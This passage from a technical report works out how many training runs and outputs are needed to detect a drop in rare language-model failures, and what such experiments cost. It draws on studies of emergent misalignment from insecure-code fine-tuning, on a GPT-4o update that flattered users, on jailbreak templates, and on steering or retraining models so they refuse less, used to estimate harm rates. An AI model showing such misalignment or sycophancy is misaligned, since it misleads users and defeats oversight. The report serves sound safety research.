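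A study with many runs can still have low power if its analysis ignores the size of each effect. Africa and Mani had 20 to 27 runs for each way of applying consistency training to models with emergent misalignment, and tested whether misalignment fell in more than half of them. To correct for making 28 such comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0018. With 20 runs, a method had to reduce misalignment in at least 18 to pass. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to work in about 92% of all possible runs, even if the runs were independent. Two methods that each succeeded in 19 of 20 runs passed, but another that succeeded in 21 of 27 did not, although it may well be useful.

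### Near-zero rates on small tests

Few intervention studies measure failures as rare as the chatbot's. Dubiński and colleagues come close in their experiments on diluting harmful training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, using three seeds for most mixtures. They asked each model the same eight questions 100 times. With up to 90% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

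These low rates depended on the prompts. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time. The same models answered both kinds of prompt, so chance variation between training runs can't explain this difference, though it might explain a difference between training mixtures. A base rate near zero on standard questions was a poor guide to the rate in a setting that resembled the training data.

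Using only eight questions also limits what can be concluded from finding no failures. Three models give 2,400 answers. If these were independent, finding no failures would rule out rates above about 0.13%, by the rule of three. But if answers to the same question have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, eight questions can't provide more information than 80 independent answers, however many answers are sampled. The upper bound on the failure rate for questions in general would then be about 4%.

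The paper also tested whether later training on good examples repairs a model. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. If all 2,400 answers counted, that would be roughly ten misaligned answers in the Python format and one on the standard questions. Comparing two repair methods at such low rates would take far more data. With 800 answers per run and c at 0.5, detecting a halving of the failure rate would take about 25 runs per arm at a rate of 0.4%, and 69 at the chatbot's rate of 0.1%.

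EMERGE, the benchmark introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, has far more questions. It covers eight kinds of misaligned behavior with about 400 test items each, and it takes ten responses to every open-ended prompt. But each pairing of a model and a data set had only one training run. For 12 of the 13 data sets, the study also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same seed. Training randomness could still explain a difference between the two runs, contrary to what the paper says, because they learn from different answers and the same seed need not push them in the same direction. At s = 2, a single pair could still detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

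The benchmark's ranking of models is based on more runs, with 13 averaged for each model's overall score. If s is 2 points in each run, two of these averages must differ by about 2.2 points for 80% power. The paper's intervals, which resample test items, separate six of the seven pairs of neighboring models, but only four of the seven gaps are larger than 2.2 points. Those four would also be large enough at s = 5, so the ranking is sound at the top and bottom and uncertain in the middle.

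*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also finds that models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in different ways. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the original eight questions, their largest difference on any one behavior was typically 28 points. Resampling the test items produced differences of only 7 points, but the study didn't measure how much two runs of the same recipe differ. If the behaviors varied independently, seed noise with s of about 11 could produce a 28-point difference on its own. That much noise would be high for ordinary fine-tuning, though some of the studies with repeated runs found more.

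Differences in judging also make rates hard to compare across papers. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers while varying the judge and whether borderline scores counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, a 9-point spread that exceeds the smallest difference one run per arm can detect at s = 2. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A low rate after a suspect training change is therefore hard to interpret without a control arm scored by the same judge.

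The next table applies the formula to several of these designs. It covers differences in percentage points between two training recipes and leaves out sampling error, so it is too optimistic for rare failures.

| Study | Runs per arm | Outputs per run | Detectable difference, s = 2 | Detectable difference, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues | 1 | 3,000 decisions | 8 points | 20 points |
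| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, one data set | 1 | up to 10 responses to each of 3,202 items | 8 points | 20 points |
| Dubiński and colleagues, most mixtures | 3 | 800 answers | 5 points | 11 points |
| Jose and Stastny | 4 and 5 | about 300 conversations | 4 points | 9 points |

The chatbot's failure rate is 0.1%, so it cannot fall by even 1 percentage point, and relative changes are more informative. At c = 0.5, with one run per arm and unlimited outputs, a comparison of the logarithms of the rates could detect a drop of about 85%, which is larger than the 50% drop the developer hopes for.

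### Comparing deployed versions

A deployed chatbot can produce enough outputs to measure even very rare failures. Suppose the developer collects 10 million outputs from the old model and 10 million from its replacement, and labels them all correctly. If the old model failed about 10,000 times, the comparison could detect a 4% drop in failures. At c = 0.5, however, the failure rates of two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 50%. The developer could therefore tell which model fails less often, but not whether the training change or run-to-run variation caused the difference.

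Successive versions of a model usually differ in several ways, which may include the training data, the reward and the system prompt. The mix of prompts from users may also change, for example if a new feature attracts programmers or if people share new jailbreaks, and the base rate of failures depends on that mix.

In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to the old or new model during the same period, so changes in the users over time don't bias the comparison. The test doesn't replicate the training, because each arm contains only one model, however many people use it.

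OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how hard it is to identify a cause afterwards. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic* (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily), and the company began to reverse it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its offline evaluations and A/B tests had looked good, but it had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

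The released model was plainly worse, so OpenAI could justify the reversal without retraining anything, but retraining would have helped with the next update. If OpenAI had repeated the full training recipe several times and every model had been sycophantic, the recipe would have been at fault. If only some had been, the same recipe might have passed a test on one run and failed on the next. Training several models without the ratings-based reward, but with everything else unchanged, would have shown whether that reward was necessary for the problem. An effect large enough for ordinary users to notice might have been detectable with only a few runs per arm.

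Testing whether several changes caused the problem together is harder. Suppose the developer suspects the new reward and the new data. The developer needs four recipes, one with both changes, two with one change each, and one with neither. The combined effect is the reward's effect with the new data minus its effect without the new data. This estimate adds up the noise from four averages instead of two, so each recipe needs twice as many runs for the same precision. There are also twice as many recipes, so the experiment needs four times as many runs in total as a comparison of two recipes that detects an effect of the same size.

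A developer who can't retrain a model can still compare a new version with earlier ones. If six earlier versions had normally distributed failure rates with no clear trend, a new version's rate would be unusual at the 5% level if it was about 2.8 standard deviations from their average. The variation between versions is a better basis for comparison than sampling error because it includes seed noise and the effects of past changes. The comparison can show that the new rate is unusual, but not which part of the update caused it.

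Deployment data can also supply prompts for controlled experiments. For its midtraining study, OpenAI selected real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which models reliably gave deceptive answers when they regenerated the last turn. Selecting these conversations raises the base rate of deception, so each run needs fewer outputs. It would also bias a comparison between the deployed model and a new run, as it did with the separately pretrained models. OpenAI gave the same conversations to three newly trained models, so the selection didn't obviously favor any of them.

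## The cost of adequate power

At c = 0.5, the chatbot's developer needs 10 to 15 runs per arm, more than most published comparisons have. The extra runs can cost a few thousand dollars or several billion, depending on the model and which training stage the developer has to repeat.

### Dividing a budget between runs and outputs

Let A be the cost of training one model and B the cost of generating and judging one output. A run with n outputs then costs A + Bn. Its measured failure rate has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/n, where σ_b² is the variance of true rates between runs and σ_w² is the variance of a single output within a run. For a given precision, the number of runs has to be proportional to that variance, so the total cost is proportional to

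(A + Bn) × (σ_b² + σ_w²/n) = Aσ_b² + Bσ_w² + Bσ_b²n + Aσ_w²/n

The first two terms on the right don't depend on n. The third grows with n and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for n gives the cheapest number of outputs per run:

n = √[(A/B) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)]

For a rare failure, σ_w² is about p and σ_b² is c²p², so their ratio is about 1/(c²p). Suppose a fine-tuning run costs $10,000 and a judged output costs $0.01. The cost ratio is then a million, and the variance ratio at the chatbot's base rate is about 4,000, so n is about 63,000. This calculation uses the old arm's failure rate. Accounting for the new arm's lower rate raises n to 69,000, which barely changes the total cost.

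With 63,000 outputs per run, detecting a halving takes 11 runs per arm. The 22 runs cost $220,000 to train and about $14,000 to test. With only 10,000 outputs per run, the developer would need 15 runs per arm and pay $303,000. A t-test adds about one run per arm. Anything from about 20,000 to 190,000 outputs per run keeps the total cost within 10% of the minimum, before rounding to whole runs.

The formula does not include the total budget, so a developer with $85,000 should still draw about 63,000 outputs per run. That developer can afford only four runs per arm, which is enough to detect a drop of about 75% if c is known.

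One cent per output is probably an overestimate for short answers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running an open model on fully used rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. At that price, generating a 500-token answer costs less than a fiftieth of a cent, so nearly all of the cent would be spent on running the judge.

Costs should be measured in money, because counting tokens can change which design looks more efficient. Ning and colleagues compared ways of using about 34 million tokens to test their search systems. Asking 446 questions and reading each set of search results once gave a standard error of 1.03 points, while asking 174 questions and reading each set five times gave 1.54. The first design was clearly more efficient by tokens. By model fees, which included discounts for cached text, the two were about equally efficient,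 although the interval was wide enough that either could be better.

### When each output costs dollars

A long agent task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, may take hundreds of model calls. In the next table, the fine-tune still costs $10,000, and only the cost of an output changes, because an output is now one completed and judged task.

| Cost per output | Outputs per run | Runs per arm | Total for both arms |
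|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 63,000 | 11 | $234,000 |
| $1 | 6,300 | 18 | $590,000 |
| $5 | 2,800 | 27 | $1.3 million |
| $20 | 1,400 | 44 | $3.3 million |

At $5 per task, testing costs more than training. The cheapest design has more runs and far fewer outputs from each, because training another model costs only as much as testing 2,000 tasks. At $20 per task, runs in the new arm average less than one failure each, so many will have none and the normal approximation behind the table becomes unreliable.

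### Three scales of training

Changing the cost per run gives the cost of the same experiment for any model. The figures below assume 15 runs per arm (30 in total) and 10,000 outputs per run.

Hardware prices vary with the date and the type of contract. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the rental price of an H100, a widely used training chip, at $2.95 an hour in late November. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists an October marketplace price of up to $1.38 for the older A100.

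| Training run | Chip-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter fine-tune | 20 (H100) | $59 | $1,800 |
| 7-billion-parameter pretraining, 210 billion tokens | 15,000 (A100) | $21,000 | $620,000 |
| Frontier run of 10²⁶ operations | 70 million (H100) | $207 million | $6.2 billion |

The 20 hours for an adapter are an assumption and would cover about 60 million tokens of training on a 70-billion-parameter model. At this scale the 300,000 judged outputs cost $3,000, more than all the training, and the allocation formula gives more runs with fewer outputs each. Using about 20 runs per arm with 4,900 outputs each would reduce the total from $4,800 to $4,300.

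The pretraining row uses the ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one such model needs about 9 × 10²¹ operations. An A100 at half its peak speed would take about 16,000 hours, close to the 15,000 in the table. However, training stopped early, after 210 billion tokens, when the models still scored at about chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. A 13-billion-parameter model that the same researchers trained for longer showed a sudden improvement only at around 800 billion tokens. If a failure depends on an ability that appears that late, each run needs about seven times the compute, and 30 runs cost more than $4 million.

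For the frontier row, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 70 million GPU-hours per run. The hourly price is less certain. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53, well above the $2.74 for completed rentals. At those prices, 30 runs cost between $5.8 billion and $7.4 billion. A large developer that owns its chips or rents them for years may pay less.

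Many leading models also need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Kaplan's remark that many took "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. At 10²⁵ operations, the 30 runs would cost about $620 million.

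Outputs cost almost nothing compared with runs this expensive. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 250,000 outputs per run reduces the number of runs needed per arm from 15 to 10. The frontier developer would spend about $50,000 on outputs instead of $3,000 and save roughly $2 billion on training.

### Repeating only the stage that changed

The frontier figure assumes that the developer repeats everything. This is necessary if the suspect documents were in the pretraining data from the start.

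Many changes come after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three successive Claude Sonnet models. The models had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 140, so much of the improvement probably came from later stages.

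Suppose the developer changes only the post-training data, and post-training takes a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations. One repetition then costs about $21 million instead of $207 million. If all runs share one base model, only post-training adds variance between them, so the minimum falls from 10 runs per arm to 5 if pre-training and post-training contribute equally to c². The experiment then costs about $210 million instead of $4.1 billion, but its conclusion applies only to that base model.

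Chang and colleagues avoided most of the pretraining cost by reusing DataDecide's billion-parameter models. By the same arithmetic, training each model on its 100 billion tokens takes about 420 H100-hours, or $1,200. Pretraining all 75 again would have cost about $93,000.

When the developer does have to repeat pretraining, the allocation formula also gives the number of post-training runs for each base model:

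J = √[(cost of pretraining / cost of post-training) × (c_P²/c_B²)]

If pretraining costs ten times as much as post-training and both contribute equally to the variance, the best number of post-training runs per base model, J, is about 3. If the developer samples plenty of outputs from each model, each arm needs seven base models and 21 post-training runs, which together cost as much as 9.1 pretraining runs. Post-training each base model once would take ten base models per arm and cost as much as 11 pretraining runs.

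### Calendar time and human labels

Eight H100s could finish the 30 adapter runs in about three days, and 256 A100s could finish the 30 pretraining runs in 73 days. A frontier developer with 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for one run and about 2.4 years for all 30, using every chip throughout. Finishing all 30 in a month would take 3 million H100s. Over 2.4 years, the developer would probably abandon the recipe being tested, so the result might no longer be useful.

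The cost of human review grows with the number of outputs. Suppose people check every output that the judge flags, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of sound outputs. The 300,000 outputs would produce about 1,700 flags. If two reviewers each spent three minutes on every flag, the review would take about 170 hours in total and cost $8,600 at $50 an hour. This is more than the combined cost of the adapter experiment's training and automatic judging.

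Using two reviewers is sensible because people often disagree about borderline answers. In a study by Chang and colleagues, two of the researchers separately labeled the same 1,200 responses. Their agreement on what counted as a refusal was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they then had to discuss every disagreement.

The developer should include this work in the cost of an output. With two reviewers, it adds almost 3 cents to the original 1 cent per output, and the cheapest design for a $10,000 fine-tune then uses about 32,000 outputs per run instead of 63,000.

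### Testing several interventions

Developers usually test more than one change. If ten harmless changes are each tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each comparison then needs stronger evidence and therefore more runs.

The developer can save runs by comparing every intervention with the same baseline arm. The table gives the cost of this design for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the same number of runs in each arm and 10,000 outputs per run.

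| Interventions | Runs per arm | Total runs | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | $620,000 |
| 5 | 22 | 132 | $2.7 million |
| 10 | 25 | 275 | $5.7 million |
| 20 | 28 | 588 | $12 million |

Sharing one baseline saves about as many runs as the stricter tests add, so the developer needs between 26 and 30 runs per intervention, however many they try. But giving every arm the same number of runs is wasteful, because every comparison depends on the baseline and its higher failure rate makes it the noisier arm. For ten interventions, 47 baseline runs and 10 runs of each new recipe would give the same power with 147 runs in total instead of 275. The larger baseline also makes it less likely that the baseline models will fail unusually often by chance and make all ten interventions look good.

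Measuring more kinds of failure takes far fewer resources than testing more interventions. The developer can check the same models for each failure, so this mainly needs more outputs, although correcting for multiple tests may also require some additional runs.

### Smaller effects, rarer failures and noisier recipes

Smaller effects need many more runs, so the cost rises steeply. The next table assumes c = 0.5 and 63,000 outputs per run.

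| Drop in the failure rate | Runs per arm | $10,000 fine-tune | 7-billion-parameter pretraining | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | $64,000 | $130,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | 11 | $234,000 | $470,000 | $4.6 billion |
| 20% | 87 | $1.8 million | $3.7 million | $36 billion |
| 10% | 379 | $8.1 million | $16 million | $157 billion |

The first row is somewhat too low for a t-test. Even so, a developer with enough resources to confirm that a document filter nearly eliminates a failure may have far too few to confirm that it removes a fifth of cases. Five improvements of that smaller size, applied together, would cut the failure rate by two-thirds if their effects multiplied. Testing all five together would then take far fewer resources than testing any one of them, though it wouldn't show which ones worked.

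A lower base rate has a surprisingly small effect on the total cost if c stays the same. The next table again uses a $10,000 fine-tune, a halving of the failure rate and one cent per output, with the number of outputs that minimizes the total cost in each case.

| Base rate | Relative spread, c | Outputs per run | Runs per arm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 11 | $224,000 |
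| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 63,000 | 11 | $234,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 200,000 | 13 | $312,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 630,000 | 18 | $590,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 32,000 | 41 | $850,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 16,000 | 160 | $3.3 million |

Studying a failure that is a thousand times rarer costs only 2.6 times as much, because the developer can make up most of the difference by sampling more outputs, which are cheap. Raising c from 0.5 to 2 multiplies the cost by 14, and sampling more outputs can't offset the increase.

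Human review becomes a major cost for the rarest failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the 36 runs would produce about 23 million outputs. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of sound outputs would flag about 114,000 of them, and only about 170 flags would be real failures. One person would need about 5,700 hours to read every flag. If each flag needs two reviewers, review would cost nearly as much as the rest of the experiment. At that base rate, a more precise judge would save more money than cheaper training.

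The developer also has to budget without knowing c. A pilot of ten $10,000 runs costs $100,000. If the pilot gives an estimate of 0.5 for c, the true value is still so uncertain that the main experiment could cost from about $130,000 to $720,000.

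## Designs that need fewer training runs

With 10,000 outputs per run and c at 0.5, the chatbot's developer needs 15 runs per arm to detect a halving of the failure rate. That number comes from the formula

K = 7.85 × [c²(1 + r²) + (1 + r)/(np)] / (1 − r)²

where r is the new failure rate divided by the old one. Better measurement of each model reduces (1 + r)/(np), the sampling error within runs. Starting both arms from the same model reduces the part that depends on c², and a larger effect increases (1 − r)². Most of these savings narrow the question that the experiment answers.

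### Prompts that draw out the failure

Suppose a set of hard prompts raises the chatbot's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Then 500 outputs per run contain as many failures as 10,000 did before, and the experiment still needs 15 runs per arm. If the developer keeps drawing 10,000 outputs per run, the number of runs per arm falls to 11. It can't fall below 10, because hard prompts don't reduce the differences between runs.

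This assumes that c and the effect of the intervention are the same on hard prompts as on ordinary ones. Suppose 8 of the chatbot's 10 failures per 10,000 outputs come from ordinary questions and 2 from jailbreaks, and that removing the documents prevents 90% of the jailbreak failures and none of the others. A test that used only jailbreaks would show a 90% drop in failures, but users would see a drop of only 18%.

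Even the wording of a prompt can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700 with the most harmful rewording.

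The most effective jailbreak also varies between runs. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates on pairs of models. The two models had the same best template 67% of the time when they were post-trained from the same pretraining run, but only 27% of the time when they came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. A developer should therefore use many templates. Testing the same models on ordinary prompts also makes sense and takes no extra training.

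### Forecasts from elicitation probabilities

A single output reveals little about a prompt on which the model rarely fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead use a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior. A developer can calculate this chance for one exact wording of a dangerous answer from the model's word probabilities, without sampling error. This calculation misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. Repeated sampling can catch those, but it takes much more compute.

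In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast these probabilities from a small test. They assume that the negative logarithm of the probability that only 1 prompt in N exceeds shrinks by a constant factor each time N grows tenfold. For example, if 1 prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of 1 in a million, and 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds 1 in 10,000, the negative base-10 logarithm falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Cutting it by a third twice more gives 2.67 and then 1.78, so 1 prompt in 10,000 should exceed about 1 in 460, and 1 in 100,000 should exceed about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

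They checked these forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to help decide whether to release a model, but errors that large could hide the effect of a training change that halves the risk. Some of the error might cancel if the models in both arms answered the same queries, but they didn't test this. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and users' queries may change.

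### Importance sampling

A developer can also sample from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration. This is called *importance sampling*. Sound outputs count as zero, and each failure counts as

P(output) / Q(output)

where P is the output's probability under the original model and Q its probability under the altered one. The average over all samples estimates the original failure rate. If the altered chatbot fails on 20% of outputs instead of 0.1%, and every failure has become 200 times as likely, each failure counts as 1/200. A sample of 10,000 then contains about 2,000 failures instead of 10.

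The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. It is precise only if the weights are similar. If the alteration makes some kinds of failure less likely, the few that are sampled get very large weights, and a sample that misses them gives an estimate that is too low. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes *umbrella sampling*, which draws from a mixture of altered distributions and so can cover failures that a single altered model would rarely produce.

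In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) altered the distribution of prompts instead of the model. They estimated how often a random prompt would make a chosen token the most probable next one in transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, and checking them took about 4 billion random prompts per distribution. With only 65,536 model calls, importance sampling was more accurate than ordinary sampling. It also tended to beat *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and extrapolates into its tail.

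Parulekar and Liu (2026) use the same kind of task in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They report that importance sampling often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero, while one form of activation extrapolation tends to overestimate it. They show that the best choice of method depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When a developer compares two training recipes, the size of the error for each recipe also matters. If the search misses the triggering prompts only for the new recipe, that recipe will appear to have eliminated the failure.

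Angell and colleagues made five safety-trained chat models less likely to refuse by adding a vector to their internal activations. This let them estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Such failures are easy to miss with few samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose its most probable next word, but with 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

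*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates the altered copy by retraining the model's weights. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the retraining, in the setting that was easiest to check. The models tested had at most 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in a million outputs from one that happens once in a billion, but detecting a halving of the failure rate would take many more samples.

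Another method keeps the original model but redirects sampling effort during generation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses generation at intervals, copies the partial outputs that seem likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. Each copy is then continued separately, and weights correct for the copying. In the paper's main example, a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version that scored partial outputs only by their current toxicity was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling.

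The developer can broaden the definition of failure after using this method and reuse the samples. In one such test, two methods based on altered models underestimated the probability of the broader failure by about 60%. The estimate from the weighted samples was within 2% when the model's internal activations helped guide the search.

All of these gains act like a larger n. The next table applies them to the chatbot with 10,000 outputs per run.

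| Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling | Equivalent outputs per run | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 15 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 13 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 11 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 11 |
| 800 | 8 million | 10 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer can get most of this benefit by drawing 100,000 ordinary outputs, which is simpler and costs little. Importance sampling is more valuable for much rarer failures. If a failure happened once in 10 million outputs, the developer would need about 400 million ordinary outputs from each run to expect 40 failures, and an 800-fold gain would reduce that to 500,000. However, Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities for fixed prompts, and the failure rate in ordinary use also depends on which prompts people send.

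### Branching both arms from one parent

The developer can reduce the variation between arms by training a single model up to the point where the recipes differ, saving a checkpoint, and starting both arms from it. Any quirk of this *parent* then affects both arms, and much of that effect cancels when the developer compares them.

The size of the gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between the failure rates of two runs that share a parent. If the arms have standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the difference within one pair has variance

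σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁

If both standard deviations equal σ, this simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for independent runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses the gain as an effective sample size, in which R paired runs give the same precision as R/(1 − ρ) independent runs. Pairing doesn't change the precision when ρ is zero and reduces it when ρ is negative.

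Chang and colleagues' estimates for jailbreaks give a rough value for ρ. Two models post-trained from the same pretraining run share the pretraining part of the variance (32% of the total) but not the post-training part (19%), so ρ is about 32/(32 + 19), or 0.63. This assumes that the intervention doesn't change the pretraining run's influence. Both shares are very uncertain, and the correlation for a rare failure could be quite different.

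If all runs in both arms start from the same parent model, only the post-training part of the variance remains, which is 37% of c². Detecting a halving of the failure rate then takes 39c² × 0.37 + 47/(np) runs per arm. At c = 0.5, the minimum with unlimited outputs falls from 10 runs per arm to 4. With 10,000 outputs per run, the requirement falls only from 15 runs per arm to 9, because sampling error is now more than half of the total variance. Increasing the sample to 100,000 outputs per run reduces the requirement to 5.

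The result then applies only to that parent. To generalize to other base models, the developer can use a different parent for each pair of runs. The parents' influence doesn't cancel completely in this design, because halving the failure rate removes more failures when the parent fails often. At c = 0.5, the developer needs at least 5 pairs.

Branching also works only for changes made after the checkpoint. If the suspect documents are spread throughout the pretraining data, the only checkpoint the runs can share is the untrained network.

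Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used a shared parent to study the last data a model sees in pretraining. They took a billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens and branched it six ways. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind, such as web text, mathematics or critiques of unsafe answers. All six then received the same instruction tuning and the same training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with three seeds each.

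After instruction tuning, the web branch and the safety branch refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered refusals by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch, a difference of 8.2 points. The standard deviation of this difference across the three seeds was 0.9 points, so three pairs were more than enough to detect it.

Their results also show how much the gain from pairing can vary. In a second experiment, they replaced the preference training with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. The loss of refusals had a standard deviation across seeds of 2.8 points in the web branch and 3.3 in the safety branch. The difference between the branches had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, compared with about 4.3 if the branches had been uncorrelated, which implies a correlation of about 0.96. In the preference-training experiment,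 matching the seeds gave no visible benefit. Three seeds are too few to estimate either correlation well.

### Why a shared seed is a weaker match

Reusing a seed seems to take fewer resources than other ways of pairing runs. It gives both arms the same starting weights and, as far as possible, the same data order. Sharma tested this in an economic simulator, training simulated governments to set taxes with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For the effect on wealth inequality under one objective, the paired confidence interval was about a fifth as wide as the unpaired one. Matching that width with independent runs would take about 21 times as many runs. The seed in this simulator also fixed the initial conditions and the random events that each government faced, so the gain may be smaller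 where the seed controls less.

Two runs seem much less likely to stay similar when a language model is trained from scratch. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks, slightly changing the weights of one copy and holding all other randomness fixed. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change later in training was not. Removing documents is a far bigger disturbance than changing one weight, and it may also shift the position of every later document in the data order. Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns also behaved almost like separate runs, even though nothing was deliberately changed.

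Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones, which is a reason to branch from a trained parent. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. They measured differences in weights, training loss and internal activations, so their results don't give a correlation between failure rates.

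Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom. With three pairs, a paired t-test has only two, so its cutoff is 4.30 standard errors instead of the 2.78 for two separate groups of three. The correlation within pairs has to exceed about 0.58 before the paired interval is typically narrower. With five pairs, it has to exceed 0.31.

### Increasing the dose

The developer can also make the effect bigger, for example by training one arm on ten times as many suspect documents. Suppose the chatbot has 5 failures per 10,000 outputs without the documents, and each normal dose of documents adds 5 more. The next table gives the number of runs needed to detect the difference, with c at 0.5 and 10,000 outputs per run.

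| Amount of suspect documents | Failures per 10,000 outputs | Drop when removed | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 50% | 15 |
| 2 times | 15 | 67% | 7 |
| 5 times | 30 | 83% | 4 |
| 10 times | 55 | 91% | 3 |

Three runs per arm can therefore show that the documents can cause the failure, but not how much removing the normal amount would help. That depends on the *dose-response curve*, which relates the amount of data to the failure rate. Suppose the developer finds 5 failures per 10,000 without the documents and 55 with ten times the normal amount. If the added failures are proportional to the amount, removing the normal amount halves the failure rate. If they grow with the square of the amount, removing it lowers the rate by only 9%. If the curve levels off, so that the normal amount already has half of the maximum effect, removing it lowers the rate by 85%.

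Lu and colleagues give some evidence about the shape of one such curve. They added the same 500 million tokens at later checkpoints, where those tokens made up a smaller fraction of all previous training.

| Tokens before the branch | Added data as a share of earlier training | Refusals protected by safety data |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
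| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

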